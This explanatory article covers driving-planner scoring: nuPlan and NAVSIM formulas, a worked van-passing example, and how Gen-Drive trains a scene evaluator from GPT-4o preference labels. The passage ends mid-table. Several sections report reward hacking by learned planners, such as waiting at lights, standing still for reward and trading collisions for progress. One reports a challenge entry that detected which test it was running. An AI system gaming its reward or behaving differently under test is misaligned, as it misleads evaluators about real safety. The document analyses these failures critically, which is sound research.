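# Learned scene evaluators and hand-designed rewards in autonomous-driving planning

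## How a driving planner uses a score

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that determines where the car goes next. Other software detects nearby road users and locates the car on a map. The planner uses that information to produce a trajectory, a sequence of positions, headings and speeds for the next few seconds, and passes it to a controller that operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Researchers call the car it controls the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle can usually do several reasonable things, such as wait behind a double-parked van or pull out around it, so the planner needs a way to rate them.

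Engineers have usually written that rating by hand, as a formula over things a computer can measure, such as collisions, progress along the route and hard braking. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards learning-based planning*, their paper on the nuPlan driving benchmark, that a formula that captures human-like driving is challenging to write and takes a lot of engineering effort to tune.

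A newer approach trains a neural network to give the score. In *Gen-Drive*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of possible futures from the same traffic situation and labelled the better one in each pair, partly with the help of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. They then trained a network to reproduce those preferences. This network is a scene evaluator. It scores the scene, meaning the joint future of the ego vehicle and the road users around it, and replaces the hand-designed score.

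### One planning cycle

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers. Route planning finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre such as following, yielding or changing lanes, and trajectory planning works out the exact motion. In its textbook form, trajectory planning is an optimisation problem. The planner looks for the controls u₁, u₂, … that minimise the total cost J(x₁, u₁) + J(x₂, u₂) + … plus a term for the vehicle's final state, where xₜ is the vehicle's state at step t. A cost is a score with its sign reversed. The solution must obey the vehicle's dynamics, stay within speed and steering limits, and avoid obstacles. Engineers have to express anything else they want from the drive in J.

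Many planners skip the full optimisation and compare a handful of candidates. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built for nuPlan, shows the whole cycle with very little machinery:

1. The planner receives a detailed map, the route, and the position and speed of every road user nearby. It searches the map for a chain of lanes along the route and takes their centreline.
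2. It forecasts the other road users by assuming that each keeps its present velocity for eight seconds.
3. It generates fifteen candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centreline, or a metre to either side.
4. It simulates each candidate for four seconds with a model of the controller and the car. The score therefore applies to the motion the car would actually make, which can differ from the line as drawn.
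5. A hand-designed score rates each simulated candidate for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and the planner picks the highest. If even that one should lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead.
6. The controller starts to follow the chosen trajectory, new observations arrive, and the cycle begins again.

The car never drives most of the trajectory it chooses. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and Gen-Drive replans every second. The score still covers the whole trajectory, because a move that looks harmless for one second can leave the car badly placed by the fifth.

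Because the planner repeats the rating every cycle, it also has limited time for each one. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning* (Yun, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 milliseconds as the typical time limit for one planning cycle in systems like Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. Gen-Drive took 484 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card to generate sixteen scenes and choose one. Huang and colleagues say this is fast enough for planning once a second, but it is nearly five times the typical limit for systems like Autoware.

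### Where the candidates come from

PDM-Closed's fifteen candidates are all variations on following one chain of lanes. Researchers who want a more varied set usually turn to imitation learning, which trains a network on recordings of human driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which training adjusts the network to minimize the average discrepancy between its output and what the expert did after each observation. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what good driving is.

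Imitation learning has two well-known weaknesses. First, a small error carries the car slightly off the human's path, into a situation that the recordings cover less well, where the next error is likely to be larger. Through this process, called covariate shift, a drift of a few centimetres from the lane centre can end with the car off the road. Second, the training objective does not measure much of what passengers and other drivers care about. It rates two trajectories equally if they lie equally far from the human's, but Yang and colleagues point out that one may be smooth while the other brakes and accelerates for no reason.

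People also drive differently in the same situation. If half the drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that can output only one trajectory may output the average, which runs into the obstacle. Diffusion models can avoid this problem. In training, a program blends a recorded trajectory with random noise, roughly as α × trajectory + σ × noise, with the share of noise varying from almost none to almost all. The network learns to recover the clean trajectory from the blend. To make a new trajectory, the planner starts with pure noise, has the network estimate the clean version, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats, typically for ten rounds. Different starting noise can lead to different plausible manoeuvres, so the planner can propose both passing on the left and passing on the right.

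*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to the ego vehicle and its neighbours together, so a sample in which the ego vehicle merges also shows whether the other driver makes room. Gen-Drive similarly starts from noisy accelerations and turning rates for fifty objects, including the ego vehicle, and refines them in ten rounds into a five-second scene.

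A generative planner samples possible futures from a distribution learned from data, but it has no basis for preferring one sample to another. Because it learns by imitation, it needs no written definition of good driving during training, but it does need one to choose which of sixteen plausible futures the car should follow.

### Choosing, training and grading

The most direct use of a score is to choose among candidates while driving. The planner executes the candidate with the highest score, which Yang and colleagues write as y* = argmax v(o, y), where o is the observation, y is a candidate available for that observation, and v is the score. When the candidates are N samples from a generative planner, this is best-of-N selection, which leaves the planner unchanged.

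*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice among candidates matters in nuPlan. The experiment copied the simulator's state at a given moment and ran every candidate from there for eight seconds, to compare the best available candidate with the one the planner picked. Improving the generator without changing the selection rule raised the best available candidate's score from 90.33 to 91.36 on a 100-point scale, but lowered the chosen candidate's score from 89.82 to 89.64. The differences are small, but the driving got slightly worse with better candidates because the selector had not improved along with them.

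A score can also train the planner through reinforcement learning. The planner acts, normally in simulation, and receives a number called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the planner's parameters to make behaviour with a high reward more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) think the method works best for fine-tuning, which means refining a planner that can already drive. They also warn that combining safety, comfort, efficiency and legality into one number can bias what the planner learns. Gen-Drive's fine-tuning treats each round of noise removal as an action and uses the scene evaluator's score for the finished scene as the reward.

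A learned reward does not have to be based on human preferences. In one set of experiments in *DriveReward* (2026), the reward for fine-tuning three driving policies is a learned model's prediction of the PDM score, a hand-designed rating of short trajectories. The case for replacing hand-written scores with learned ones therefore depends on where the labels came from, because a network may have learned only the hand-written formula.

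The remaining use of a score is grading, which means rating a drive after it is over to compare planners or decide whether one is ready for the road. A grading score can take as long as needed to compute, and it can use what the other cars actually did, whereas a score used during the drive has only forecasts. A training reward must meet a harder requirement than either, because it has to give sensible values for whatever odd behaviour a half-trained planner produces. A score that works well for grading may therefore still work badly as a training reward.

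In practice, these jobs overlap. Dauner and colleagues say that the score PDM-Closed uses to pick its trajectory closely resembles the metrics nuPlan uses to grade the drive. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses a partly separate AI system called the Critic to find faults in its driving. The company explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a good critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, and the Critic also helps train the driving system through reinforcement learning. A blind spot in the shared model could therefore affect both the driving and the Critic's assessment of it.

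### The case for a learned score

The new component in Gen-Drive is a vision-language model (VLM). VLMs learn from very large collections of images and text, so they can interpret a traffic scene using general knowledge that no engineer has put into a formula. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where a VLM can signal that the car should take another route even though the lanes may be physically clear. Waymo also finds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, weak at judging space. Speed hardly matters in Gen-Drive because the VLM labels examples before training and takes no part in the driving, but poor spatial judgment could matter a good deal because comparing two trajectories depends largely on gaps and distances.

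Huang and colleagues motivate their design in a few paragraphs and do not set it out as a formal argument. Reconstructed, the argument needs five premises:

1. Hand-designed scores misrank driving in ways that matter.
2. Labels made with a VLM's help track competent human judgement.
3. An evaluator fitted to those labels scores correctly the scenes that the planner will produce.
4. Choosing or training by the evaluator's score gives better driving than a hand-designed score does.
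5. The closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions change what happens next in the simulation, can detect the difference.

The first premise depends largely on the words "in ways that matter", because any formula will misrank some pair of trajectories. The mistake has no effect if the pair never comes up, or if both are poor and the planner has a third option that is plainly better. Huang and colleagues write that metrics such as the PDM score may not reflect human values accurately across different scenarios. They give this as a reason for their approach but do not measure how often it happens.

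Good labels don't guarantee a good evaluator. Even if every label matched a careful driver's judgment, a network trained on them could learn a shortcut, such as giving higher scores to trajectories with plenty of movement. It could also be accurate on scenes like the labelled ones and unreliable on others. This second problem could affect Gen-Drive, because the labelled scenes came from the planner before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes the scenes that the planner produces.

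The claim that a learned evaluator improves driving requires only that it choose better than the hand-designed formula, so a mediocre evaluator is enough if the formula is worse. If all sixteen candidates are much alike, even an excellent evaluator may make no visible difference.

nuPlan's own closed-loop score is hand-designed, so it is an awkward test for a learned evaluator meant to improve on hand-designed scores. If formulas misrank driving in ways that matter, this one may misrank the planners, and a learned evaluator's win would mean little while its loss could be blamed on the score. Huang and colleagues do partly blame the score for Gen-Drive's loss. PDM-Closed scored higher than every version of Gen-Drive, and they reply that it is optimised for nuPlan's metrics and may not drive like a human. They may well be right, but anyone whose planner loses to Gen-Drive could say the same,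 so settling the matter takes evidence from outside the benchmark.

The five premises leave open whether the advantage in driving survives stronger optimisation, which matters for safety. Picking the best of sixteen samples is weak optimisation. Every candidate comes from a model of human driving, so even a mistaken evaluator will usually pick something a person might have done. Fine-tuning optimises much more strongly. Over hundreds of updates the planner moves towards whatever the evaluator rates highly, and if the evaluator overrates some strange manoeuvre, the planner will tend to learn it and use it often. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. Huang and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at 1,000 steps because driving performance declined beyond that point, and they suggest that the planner may have been exploiting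 the reward.

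## What hand-designed driving scores measure and how planners exploit them

The argument for learned evaluators starts from the claim that hand-designed scores misrank driving in important ways. Whether they do depends on what the formulas contain, and the main formulas are short enough to write out in full.

### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan simulates a drive of fifteen seconds and computes eight numbers from it. Four of them are multipliers, which can wipe out the whole score:

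- **Collisions:** 1 if the car causes none, otherwise ½ or 0.
- **Drivable area:** 1 if the car stays on surfaces meant for driving, otherwise 0.
- **Making progress:** 0 if the car gets stuck, otherwise 1.
- **Driving direction:** ½ or 0 if the car travels too far in a lane that belongs to oncoming traffic, otherwise 1.

The other four go into a weighted average. Time to collision, which checks that the car always has enough time in hand before it would hit something, has a weight of 5. Progress along the route also has 5, keeping to the speed limit has 4 and comfort has 2. The full formula is:

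score = collisions × drivable area × making progress × driving direction × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

The formula printed in Karnchanachari and colleagues' paper omits the division by 16 needed to keep the score between 0 and 1. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training planners by reinforcement learning, includes it.

A drive with no violations that makes 80% of the expected progress scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16 = 15/16, or 0.94. A collision multiplier of 0 would reduce this score to 0, and a multiplier of ½ would reduce it to 0.47.

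The weights determine how planners can trade one metric against another. Failing comfort completely lowers the weighted average by 2/16, as much as losing 40% of the progress. A car that never moves could still pass on time to collision, speed limit and comfort, which would give it 11/16, or 0.69. The making-progress multiplier prevents this by reducing the car's score to 0.

Comfort is subjective, so scoring it requires someone to choose numerical thresholds. nuPlan's thresholds come from the human driving in its dataset, and Jaeger and colleagues list them. Braking counts as comfortable up to 4.05 metres per second squared, which would stop a car from 50 km/h in about three and a half seconds. A car that brakes just inside that limit gets the same comfort score as one that hardly brakes at all.

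The formula has no term for running a red light or a stop sign. Jaeger and colleagues explain that the human drivers in the dataset are regularly recorded crossing red lights and stop-sign areas, partly because people do this and partly because the labels are wrong. nuPlan's software infers the colour of each light from the way traffic moves around it, so some mistakes are unavoidable. A red-light penalty would therefore lower the score for some good driving, but without one a planner can run a light and lose no points, as long as it doesn't hit anybody or come too close.

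### The PDM score and its extension

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark for planners that work from camera images and other raw sensor data. The planner sees one moment of a real recording and commits to a four-second trajectory, and a simple simulation then plays that trajectory out. The PDM score rates the result:

PDM score = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

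The formula has no speed-limit term because it began as the internal score of PDM-Closed. In *Predictive Driver Model*, their technical report on the planner, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues say they left the term out because none of the planner's candidates can exceed the limit. *NAVSIM* then applied the formula, still without the term, to planners that have no such restriction.

The progress term also uses PDM-Closed, dividing the distance a planner covers by the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover in the same scene and capping the result at 1. If PDM-Closed would cover less than five metres, the benchmark ignores low progress.

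The exact weights seem to matter less than the choice of terms. The top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge kept their places when the organisers gave every term in the average the same weight.

*NAVSIM* also removed every scene in which the human driver's trajectory scored below 0.8, to discard bad annotations and ensure that each scene had an acceptable solution. But this rule removes any scene where the human drove sensibly and the formula wrongly gave a low score. The human average of 95% on the remaining scenes is weak evidence that the formula agrees with good drivers, because the benchmark had already removed the worst disagreements.

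*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) found that scores taken from NAVSIM left out parts of driving, which could lead to unsafe behaviour, and added terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and smoothness between successive plans. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adapted this expanded score for the second version of NAVSIM as the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS). The table compares the three scores.

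| Term | nuPlan closed-loop score | PDM score | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | multiplier | multiplier | multiplier |
| Drivable area | multiplier | multiplier | multiplier |
| Driving direction | multiplier | none | multiplier |
| Making progress | multiplier | none | none |
| Red lights | none | none | multiplier |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Progress | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 4 | none | none |
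| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Lane keeping | none | none | 2 |
| Sum of weights | 16 | 12 | 16 |

EPDMS has two comfort terms. History comfort joins the plan to the last 1.5 seconds of the human's driving and checks the combined trajectory for jolts. Extended comfort compares each plan with the one before it and fails the planner if the two differ too much in acceleration or turning.

The more unusual addition is a filter that checks how the human driver scored on each term in the same scene before the formula uses that term. If the human scored 0, the planner gets 1 whatever it did. Cao and colleagues give two cases in their supplement where this filter is needed. In one, a truck hides a traffic signal and the dataset records the light as red, although the video shows it was green. In the other, a driver safely takes a narrow turn past a parked car, but the time-to-collision term drops to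 0 because the driver's path briefly points towards the parked car.

### Passing a van

The filter matters most when a good driver has to break a rule. Suppose a double-parked van blocks the lane. One car pulls out around it and stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, so it scores 0 for lane keeping. It also covers four metres on the wrong side of the road within one second, which halves its score, because the driving-direction multiplier is ½ for distances from two metres up to six. It gets full marks on everything else, including progress. A second car stays in the lane, creeps up behind the van and makes 40% of the reference progress, with full marks on everything else.

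Under EPDMS without the filter, the car that passes scores ½ × (5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.44. The car that stays behind scores (5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.81. With the filter, the result depends on what the human did in the recording:

| Score | Passes the van | Stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| EPDMS without the filter | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| EPDMS, human passed and covered 7 m on the wrong side in a second | 1.00 | 0.81 |
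| EPDMS, human passed and covered 4 m on the wrong side in a second | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| EPDMS, human crept forward in the lane | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The filter ranks the passing car first when the human passed quickly, but not when the human passed slowly. The formula waives a term only if the human scored exactly 0 on it, so a human score of ½ leaves the planner's penalty in place. A planner is therefore treated more leniently when the human's violation was worse. This is probably an oversight, because Cao and colleagues describe the filter as ignoring any violation that the human also committed. *CLOVER* (2026), which describes another planner graded on the benchmark, gives the same formula, so the condition isn't a misprint.

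The two cars' scores are closer when the passing car swerves less. If it fails only lane keeping and never crosses into the oncoming lane, it scores 14/16, or 0.88. Without the filter, the car that stays behind then scores higher if it makes more than 60% of the reference progress.

Matching the reference planner's progress may not be hard, because that planner, PDM-Closed, can shift only a metre to either side of its centreline. If a van blocks the lane completely, PDM-Closed has to stop behind it, and a car that stops just as promptly gets the full progress score. A car that passes the van may travel three times as far, but it gets no credit for the extra distance because the score is capped at the reference's progress.

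Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also has a drawback. People sometimes drive badly, and if the human driver ran a red light, the filter removes the penalty for any planner that does the same.

Small differences in the software also change the results. Cao and colleagues warn that switching the filter on or off, or using a newer version of numpy, a standard numerical library, can affect the score. The Autoware Foundation's version exempts extended comfort from the filter, while *DriveFuture* (2026) specifies a "corrected official implementation". EPDMS scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the papers give the same formula.

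### Selecting with the grading formula

PDM-Closed shows how far a planner can get by choosing its trajectories with nearly the same formula that grades them. Its fifteen candidates come from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The planner treats a red light as a stationary object, so every candidate stops for it. After simulating the candidates, it scores each one as follows:

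1. It multiplies together the scores for at-fault collisions, drivable area and driving direction.
2. It divides the candidate's progress by the progress of the best candidate that broke none of those three rules.
3. It averages time to collision, progress and comfort with nuPlan's weights of 5, 5 and 2, and multiplies the average by the result of step 1.

Of nuPlan's eight measures, only the speed limit and the making-progress check are missing. The making-progress check requires knowing what the human driver did.

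Jaeger and colleagues tested both planners on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan simulations, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements. Plain IDM scored 75.6 out of 100 and PDM-Closed scored 92.8. Both planners follow a lane centreline and use the same car-following formula, so most of the gain must come from PDM-Closed generating several candidates and choosing well among them.

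PLUTO, a planner that learns from human driving, gives a cleaner test. Using PDM-Closed's simulation and scoring to choose among PLUTO's trajectories raised its score from 88.7 to 92.6. In reactive traffic, where other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle, the score rose from 78.0 to 89.7.

Some of this is better driving rather than exploitation. In the first comparison, choosing by the formula raised PLUTO's collision score from 95.8 to 97.9, so it hit things less often, as the score's designers hoped.

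The 2023 nuPlan challenge graded planners in closed loop, by simulating the drive, and in open loop, by measuring how closely the planned trajectory matched the human's. Dauner and colleagues, who won the challenge, noticed that the closed-loop score depended almost entirely on the first two seconds of the plan, while the open-loop score depended mostly on where the plan ended. So their entry took the first two seconds from PDM-Closed and the rest from a network that forecasts human driving. This raised the open-loop score from 44 to 84 but left the closed-loop scores unchanged, so the car drove no better in simulation.

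To save computing time, the entry also detected which of the two tests it was in by checking whether the car had moved where the previous plan would have sent it. Dauner and colleagues removed this check from the later version of the planner.

Adding a term to a driving score can reveal a planner's weakness that the other terms don't measure. PDM-Closed scores about 95 for comfort in nuPlan, but its internal score has no term for consistency between one plan and the next. Cao and colleagues measured this consistency with a metric called extended comfort, on which PDM-Closed scored 36.0 in real scenes and 29.7 in synthetic ones. It still led their leaderboard in March 2026, with an EPDMS of 56.6, because extended comfort has only 2/16 of the weight.

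PDM-Closed had two other advantages on that leaderboard. It receives the exact positions of everything around it, whereas most of its rivals work from sensor data. It also scored 100 for progress, as expected, because progress is measured relative to PDM-Closed itself. The runner-up, DrivoR, scored about 75 for progress and 54.5 overall. That gap of roughly 25 points in progress is worth about 8 points in the weighted average, and only 2.1 points separate the two planners overall, so using PDM-Closed as the reference may well have decided first place.

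DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (2026), chooses among candidate trajectories by rating them with the benchmark's own subscores and weights. The top two planners on the leaderboard therefore both select trajectories using something close to the score used to grade them, although one follows hand-written rules and the other is a neural network.

### Rewards that teach a car to wait

Reinforcement learning optimizes against a formula more strongly than selection does. Early work on driving used very simple rewards, such as forward speed, and ended the episode when the car made a serious mistake. These rewards worked on empty roads, but researchers found that they gave the planner too little guidance in traffic and began to add separate terms for speed, position, orientation and comfort. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, examines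 how these rewards are designed, and Jaeger and colleagues cite it for the practice of adding up many terms.

In Roach, a well-known planner from 2021, hand-written rules compute the speed, position and heading the car should have at each moment, and the reward increases as the car gets closer to them. The feedback is dense, meaning the planner gets a useful signal at every step rather than only at the end of the route.

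Jaeger and colleagues trained planners with this reward in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, and some of them learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light were red for thirty seconds and green for five, a car that never moved would receive the full speed reward 86% of the time, without the risk of crossing the junction. Many of these planners stopped doing this with more training, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual, apparently to increase their chance of arriving on red.

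A different failure appeared when Jaeger and colleagues increased the size of the mini-batch, which is the number of simulated steps the algorithm averages over in each update. Larger mini-batches let researchers spread the work over more computers and train on more data. Jaeger and colleagues measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With the Roach reward, the score fell from 34 to 2 when the mini-batch grew from 256 steps to 1,024. On many routes the car didn't drive, because a stationary car in the right spot and facing the right way already earns most of the position and orientation rewards. They suggest that averaging over more steps removes the random variation that would otherwise push the planner out of this behavior.

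Their alternative reward pays only for completing the route. At each step it is:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × soft penalties − terminal penalty

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding or leaving the lane. A collision or red-light violation ends the episode and deducts one extra point. The route contains only 100 points, so waiting earns nothing. With a mini-batch of 256, this reward led to a driving score of 21, worse than with Roach's reward, but the score reached 38 with a mini-batch of 1,024. Both rewards were used with the same algorithm, so the rewards explain why the larger mini-batch affected the results differently.

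Jaeger and colleagues got the paper's headline score of 64 by training for 300 million simulated steps, using a planner that could see further and had less guidance about its route. That planner scored 31 after ten million steps. The rise to 64 came from more data and larger mini-batches, which the reward made possible. A rule-based planner with advance information about the test scenarios scored higher, at 73.

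### The same reward in nuPlan

In nuPlan the simple reward failed at first. A simulation lasts fifteen seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and after that point driving safely earned no more reward. The planners became aggressive and less careful to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this with a survival bonus, a constant reward at every step until the episode ends, which makes up 60 of the 100 available points. In principle a car could collect those 60 points by standing still, but the trained planner didn't. Each simulation starts at the human driver's speed, which makes it hard for a planner to discover that standing still earns points.

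With the bonus, the planner scored 91.3 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, the best results of any purely learned planner in the main comparison. PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1.

In an appendix, Jaeger and colleagues report higher scores for a second version, trained on twice as much data (a billion steps) with a reward that adds up progress, time to collision, speed limit and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's score. It scored 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, beating PDM-Closed in both. The non-reactive score also beat the recorded human driver's 93.5 with nuPlan's standard controller. The controller lowers the human's score, which rises to 96.4 when the simulated car follows the recorded path exactly.

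In non-reactive traffic, the improvement came from comfort, which rose from 89.1 to 97.1, and progress, which rose from 94.4 to 96.1. The collision score went from 97.4 to 97.2, so the planner gained 2.6 points overall without getting better at avoiding collisions.

The comparison with PDM-Closed is more troubling, because the tuned planner finished ahead despite a worse collision score. It scored 97.2 against PDM-Closed's 98.1, a gap equal to about ten drives in 1,118 with a full collision penalty. It won mainly because its progress score was four points higher, which added about 1.25 points to the overall score after weighting, but few people would accept more crashes for 4% more progress. Within a single drive, progress can't make up for a multiplier of 0. But nuPlan averages the scores of all the drives, so a planner can offset extra crashes by making more progress in the drives where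 it doesn't crash. Some of these crashes may be artefacts of simulated traffic, but the gap is nearly as large when the other vehicles react.

Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend the tuned reward for general use. In early CARLA experiments, where cars start from rest, the reward made the planner worse because a parked car gets full marks for speed-limit compliance, comfort and time to collision.

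### Bad formulas and the limits of formulas

The worst of these failures come from bad design. Jaeger and colleagues replaced a reward that favored standing at traffic lights with another hand-written one that rewards distance. Fixing the half-penalty in the EPDMS filter would take a one-line change. The missing red-light term in nuPlan's score is partly due to faulty labels, and an evaluator trained on the same labels could go wrong in the same scenes.

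A learned evaluator would not solve the problem of averaging either. If it gave each drive a single score and researchers averaged those scores, a planner could still make up for crashes with more progress. Researchers can fix this by reporting collisions separately, whether the score is learned or hand-designed.

Most of the evidence for the first premise is arguably evidence against particular formulas rather than against hand-written scores in general, but repaired formulas have often needed further repairs. Even the "simple" CARLA reward has six conditions that end the episode and five soft penalties, each with its own threshold. One of the penalties was added because planners trained without it ignored lanes altogether, and the survival bonus was added because a new simulator exposed another gap in the reward. In each case, the engineers discovered the flaw by watching a planner exploit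 it, which is tolerable in simulation but would be dangerous on a public road.

The van is a harder case for hand design. Whether a car should cross the centre line depends on why it is doing so, whether the van is about to move off, and how much room there is in the other lane. Engineers could write rules for each of these, but they would also need rules for cyclists, roadworks and fallen branches. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by looking up what a human did in the same scene. This works for grading, where a recording exists, but a planner on the road can't use the filter to choose its next move because it has no recording of what a good driver would do next.

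These calculations show that the formulas can misrank sensible driving, but finding out how often they do requires a comparison with human judgments. The premise is strongest for manoeuvres like passing the van, where the right choice depends on context. In those cases, a network trained on people's preferences might supply the judgment the formulas lack when the car has to choose.

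## How a scene evaluator is learned from preference labels

The preferences used to train Gen-Drive's evaluator come from comparing scenes with simple geometric checks and GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Huang and colleagues considered having human annotators make the comparisons, but a large dataset would have taken too much work. They also decided against rating scenes one at a time, because even people struggle to score a driving scene accurately.

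### Generating scenes to compare

Gen-Drive's diffusion model generates the scenes from the ego vehicle's route, 350 pieces of the map and two seconds of past movement for 100 objects. For each of 10 half-second steps, it outputs an acceleration and a turning rate for the ego vehicle and the 49 road users nearest to it. A simple motion model converts these 50 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 numbers into positions, headings and speeds.

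Huang and colleagues trained the generator on 450,000 recorded segments. They added the same level of noise to every road user's movements at once, so the network had to recover movements that were consistent with each other. This helped the ego vehicle's driving. A version that generated only the ego vehicle's path did worse in simulation, mainly because the car sometimes failed to move. A version that generated 100 road users also did worse than one that generated 50.

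A judge has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical scenes. To make the scenes more varied, Huang and colleagues grouped five-second movements from the data into 32 clusters and took a typical goal, which they call an anchor, from each. They then steered the noise removal towards each anchor in turn, which produced 32 different plans for every starting situation, each with its own reactions from the other road users.

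The anchors also make the labelled scenes unlike those the evaluator later ranks. During driving, Gen-Drive generates sixteen scenes from different random noise, and most of them should look like something a person might do. An anchor taken from a left turn, however, can point the car at the kerb on a straight road. Comparing that plan with a sensible one gives a correct label, but the comparison is easy and may teach the evaluator little about choosing between two plausible ways to merge.

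### Labelling the pairs

Thirty-two plans make 496 possible pairs. Huang and colleagues collected 50 comparisons in each of 5,000 situations, or 250,000 in total, and labelled them in three steps:

1. A program measures how much the two planned trajectories differ.
2. It checks for collisions and for leaving the road, to filter out obvious failures.
3. If these measures can't separate the two plans, GPT-4o decides.

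GPT-4o receives the current front-camera image and two bird's-eye views, one each for scenes A and B, each covering 100 by 100 metres. Each view shows the ego vehicle's plan in green and the other road users' predicted paths in orange. The prompt also lists both plans' waypoints, with position, heading and velocity every half-second. GPT-4o is instructed to consider interactions and traffic rules, and to answer that A is better, B is better or the two are equally good.

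The prompt asks for the verdict before the reasons. A language model writes its answer in order, so the written reasons can't have helped it reach the verdict. In Huang and colleagues' printed example, GPT-4o chooses plan B because its waypoints are more spread out and its path curves more, which GPT-4o describes as "agile responsiveness to traffic conditions". The printed reasons don't identify any vehicle that plan B responds to. One example can't establish an error rate, but if GPT-4o often judges plans this way, the evaluator will learn to reward swerving.

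*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) prompts a VLM to describe the road, find the important objects, predict what each will do and assess the risks before it picks a trajectory.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 250,000 comparisons GPT-4o decided. If the collision and off-road checks settled most of them, the evaluator learned mainly from two hand-written rules already in both nuPlan's score and the PDM score. The anchors make this fairly likely, because a plan that aims where there is no road will often fail the off-road check.

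### The network

The evaluator receives the map and a finished scene, which consists of the future movements of all 50 road users. A transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to each other, converts each road user and piece of map into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the ego vehicle's list with information from everything around it into one summary of the scene, centred on the ego vehicle's plan.

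Two small networks, called heads, take this summary as input. The scoring head outputs a single number, the scene's score. The reconstruction head is trained to reproduce the ego vehicle's trajectory. It isn't used to choose a plan, but Huang and colleagues found that it made training more stable and effective. This is probably because the summary then has to contain the whole trajectory, not just a few crude clues.

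The evaluator doesn't receive the camera picture. Suppose GPT-4o preferred a plan because the picture showed a police officer waving traffic through. The officer is missing from the evaluator's input, so in training the label either acts as noise or becomes associated with some accidental feature of the geometry. Gen-Drive therefore can't pass on all of a VLM's information about a scene, even if every label is right.

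Huang and colleagues trained Gen-Drive's evaluator for 50 passes through the data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that developers most often train reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting. He means language models, which are much larger than this evaluator, so 50 passes may be reasonable here. The usual check for overfitting is accuracy on comparisons that the network never trained on. Huang and colleagues don't report this accuracy, only some example scores and how well the car drove.

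### From comparisons to a loss

To train the network, Huang and colleagues need a loss, a number that is high when the scores disagree with the labels. They use one based on the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It estimates hidden strengths from the results of paired contests, such as football matches. Here the contestants are scenes. Lambert gives the derivation, which takes four steps for an accepted scene A and a rejected scene B:

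1. Each scene has a positive strength p, and the probability that the judge prefers A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).
2. A network's score R can be negative, so set p = e^R. The probability becomes e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).
3. Divide the top and bottom by e^R(A). This gives 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), which is the sigmoid function σ applied to the difference R(A) − R(B).
4. Choose the network's parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of all the probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum.

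The loss for one comparison is therefore:

loss = −log σ(R(A) − R(B))

If the accepted scene scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, and −log 0.82 is 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for other scores.

| Accepted scene | Rejected scene | Probability of the recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
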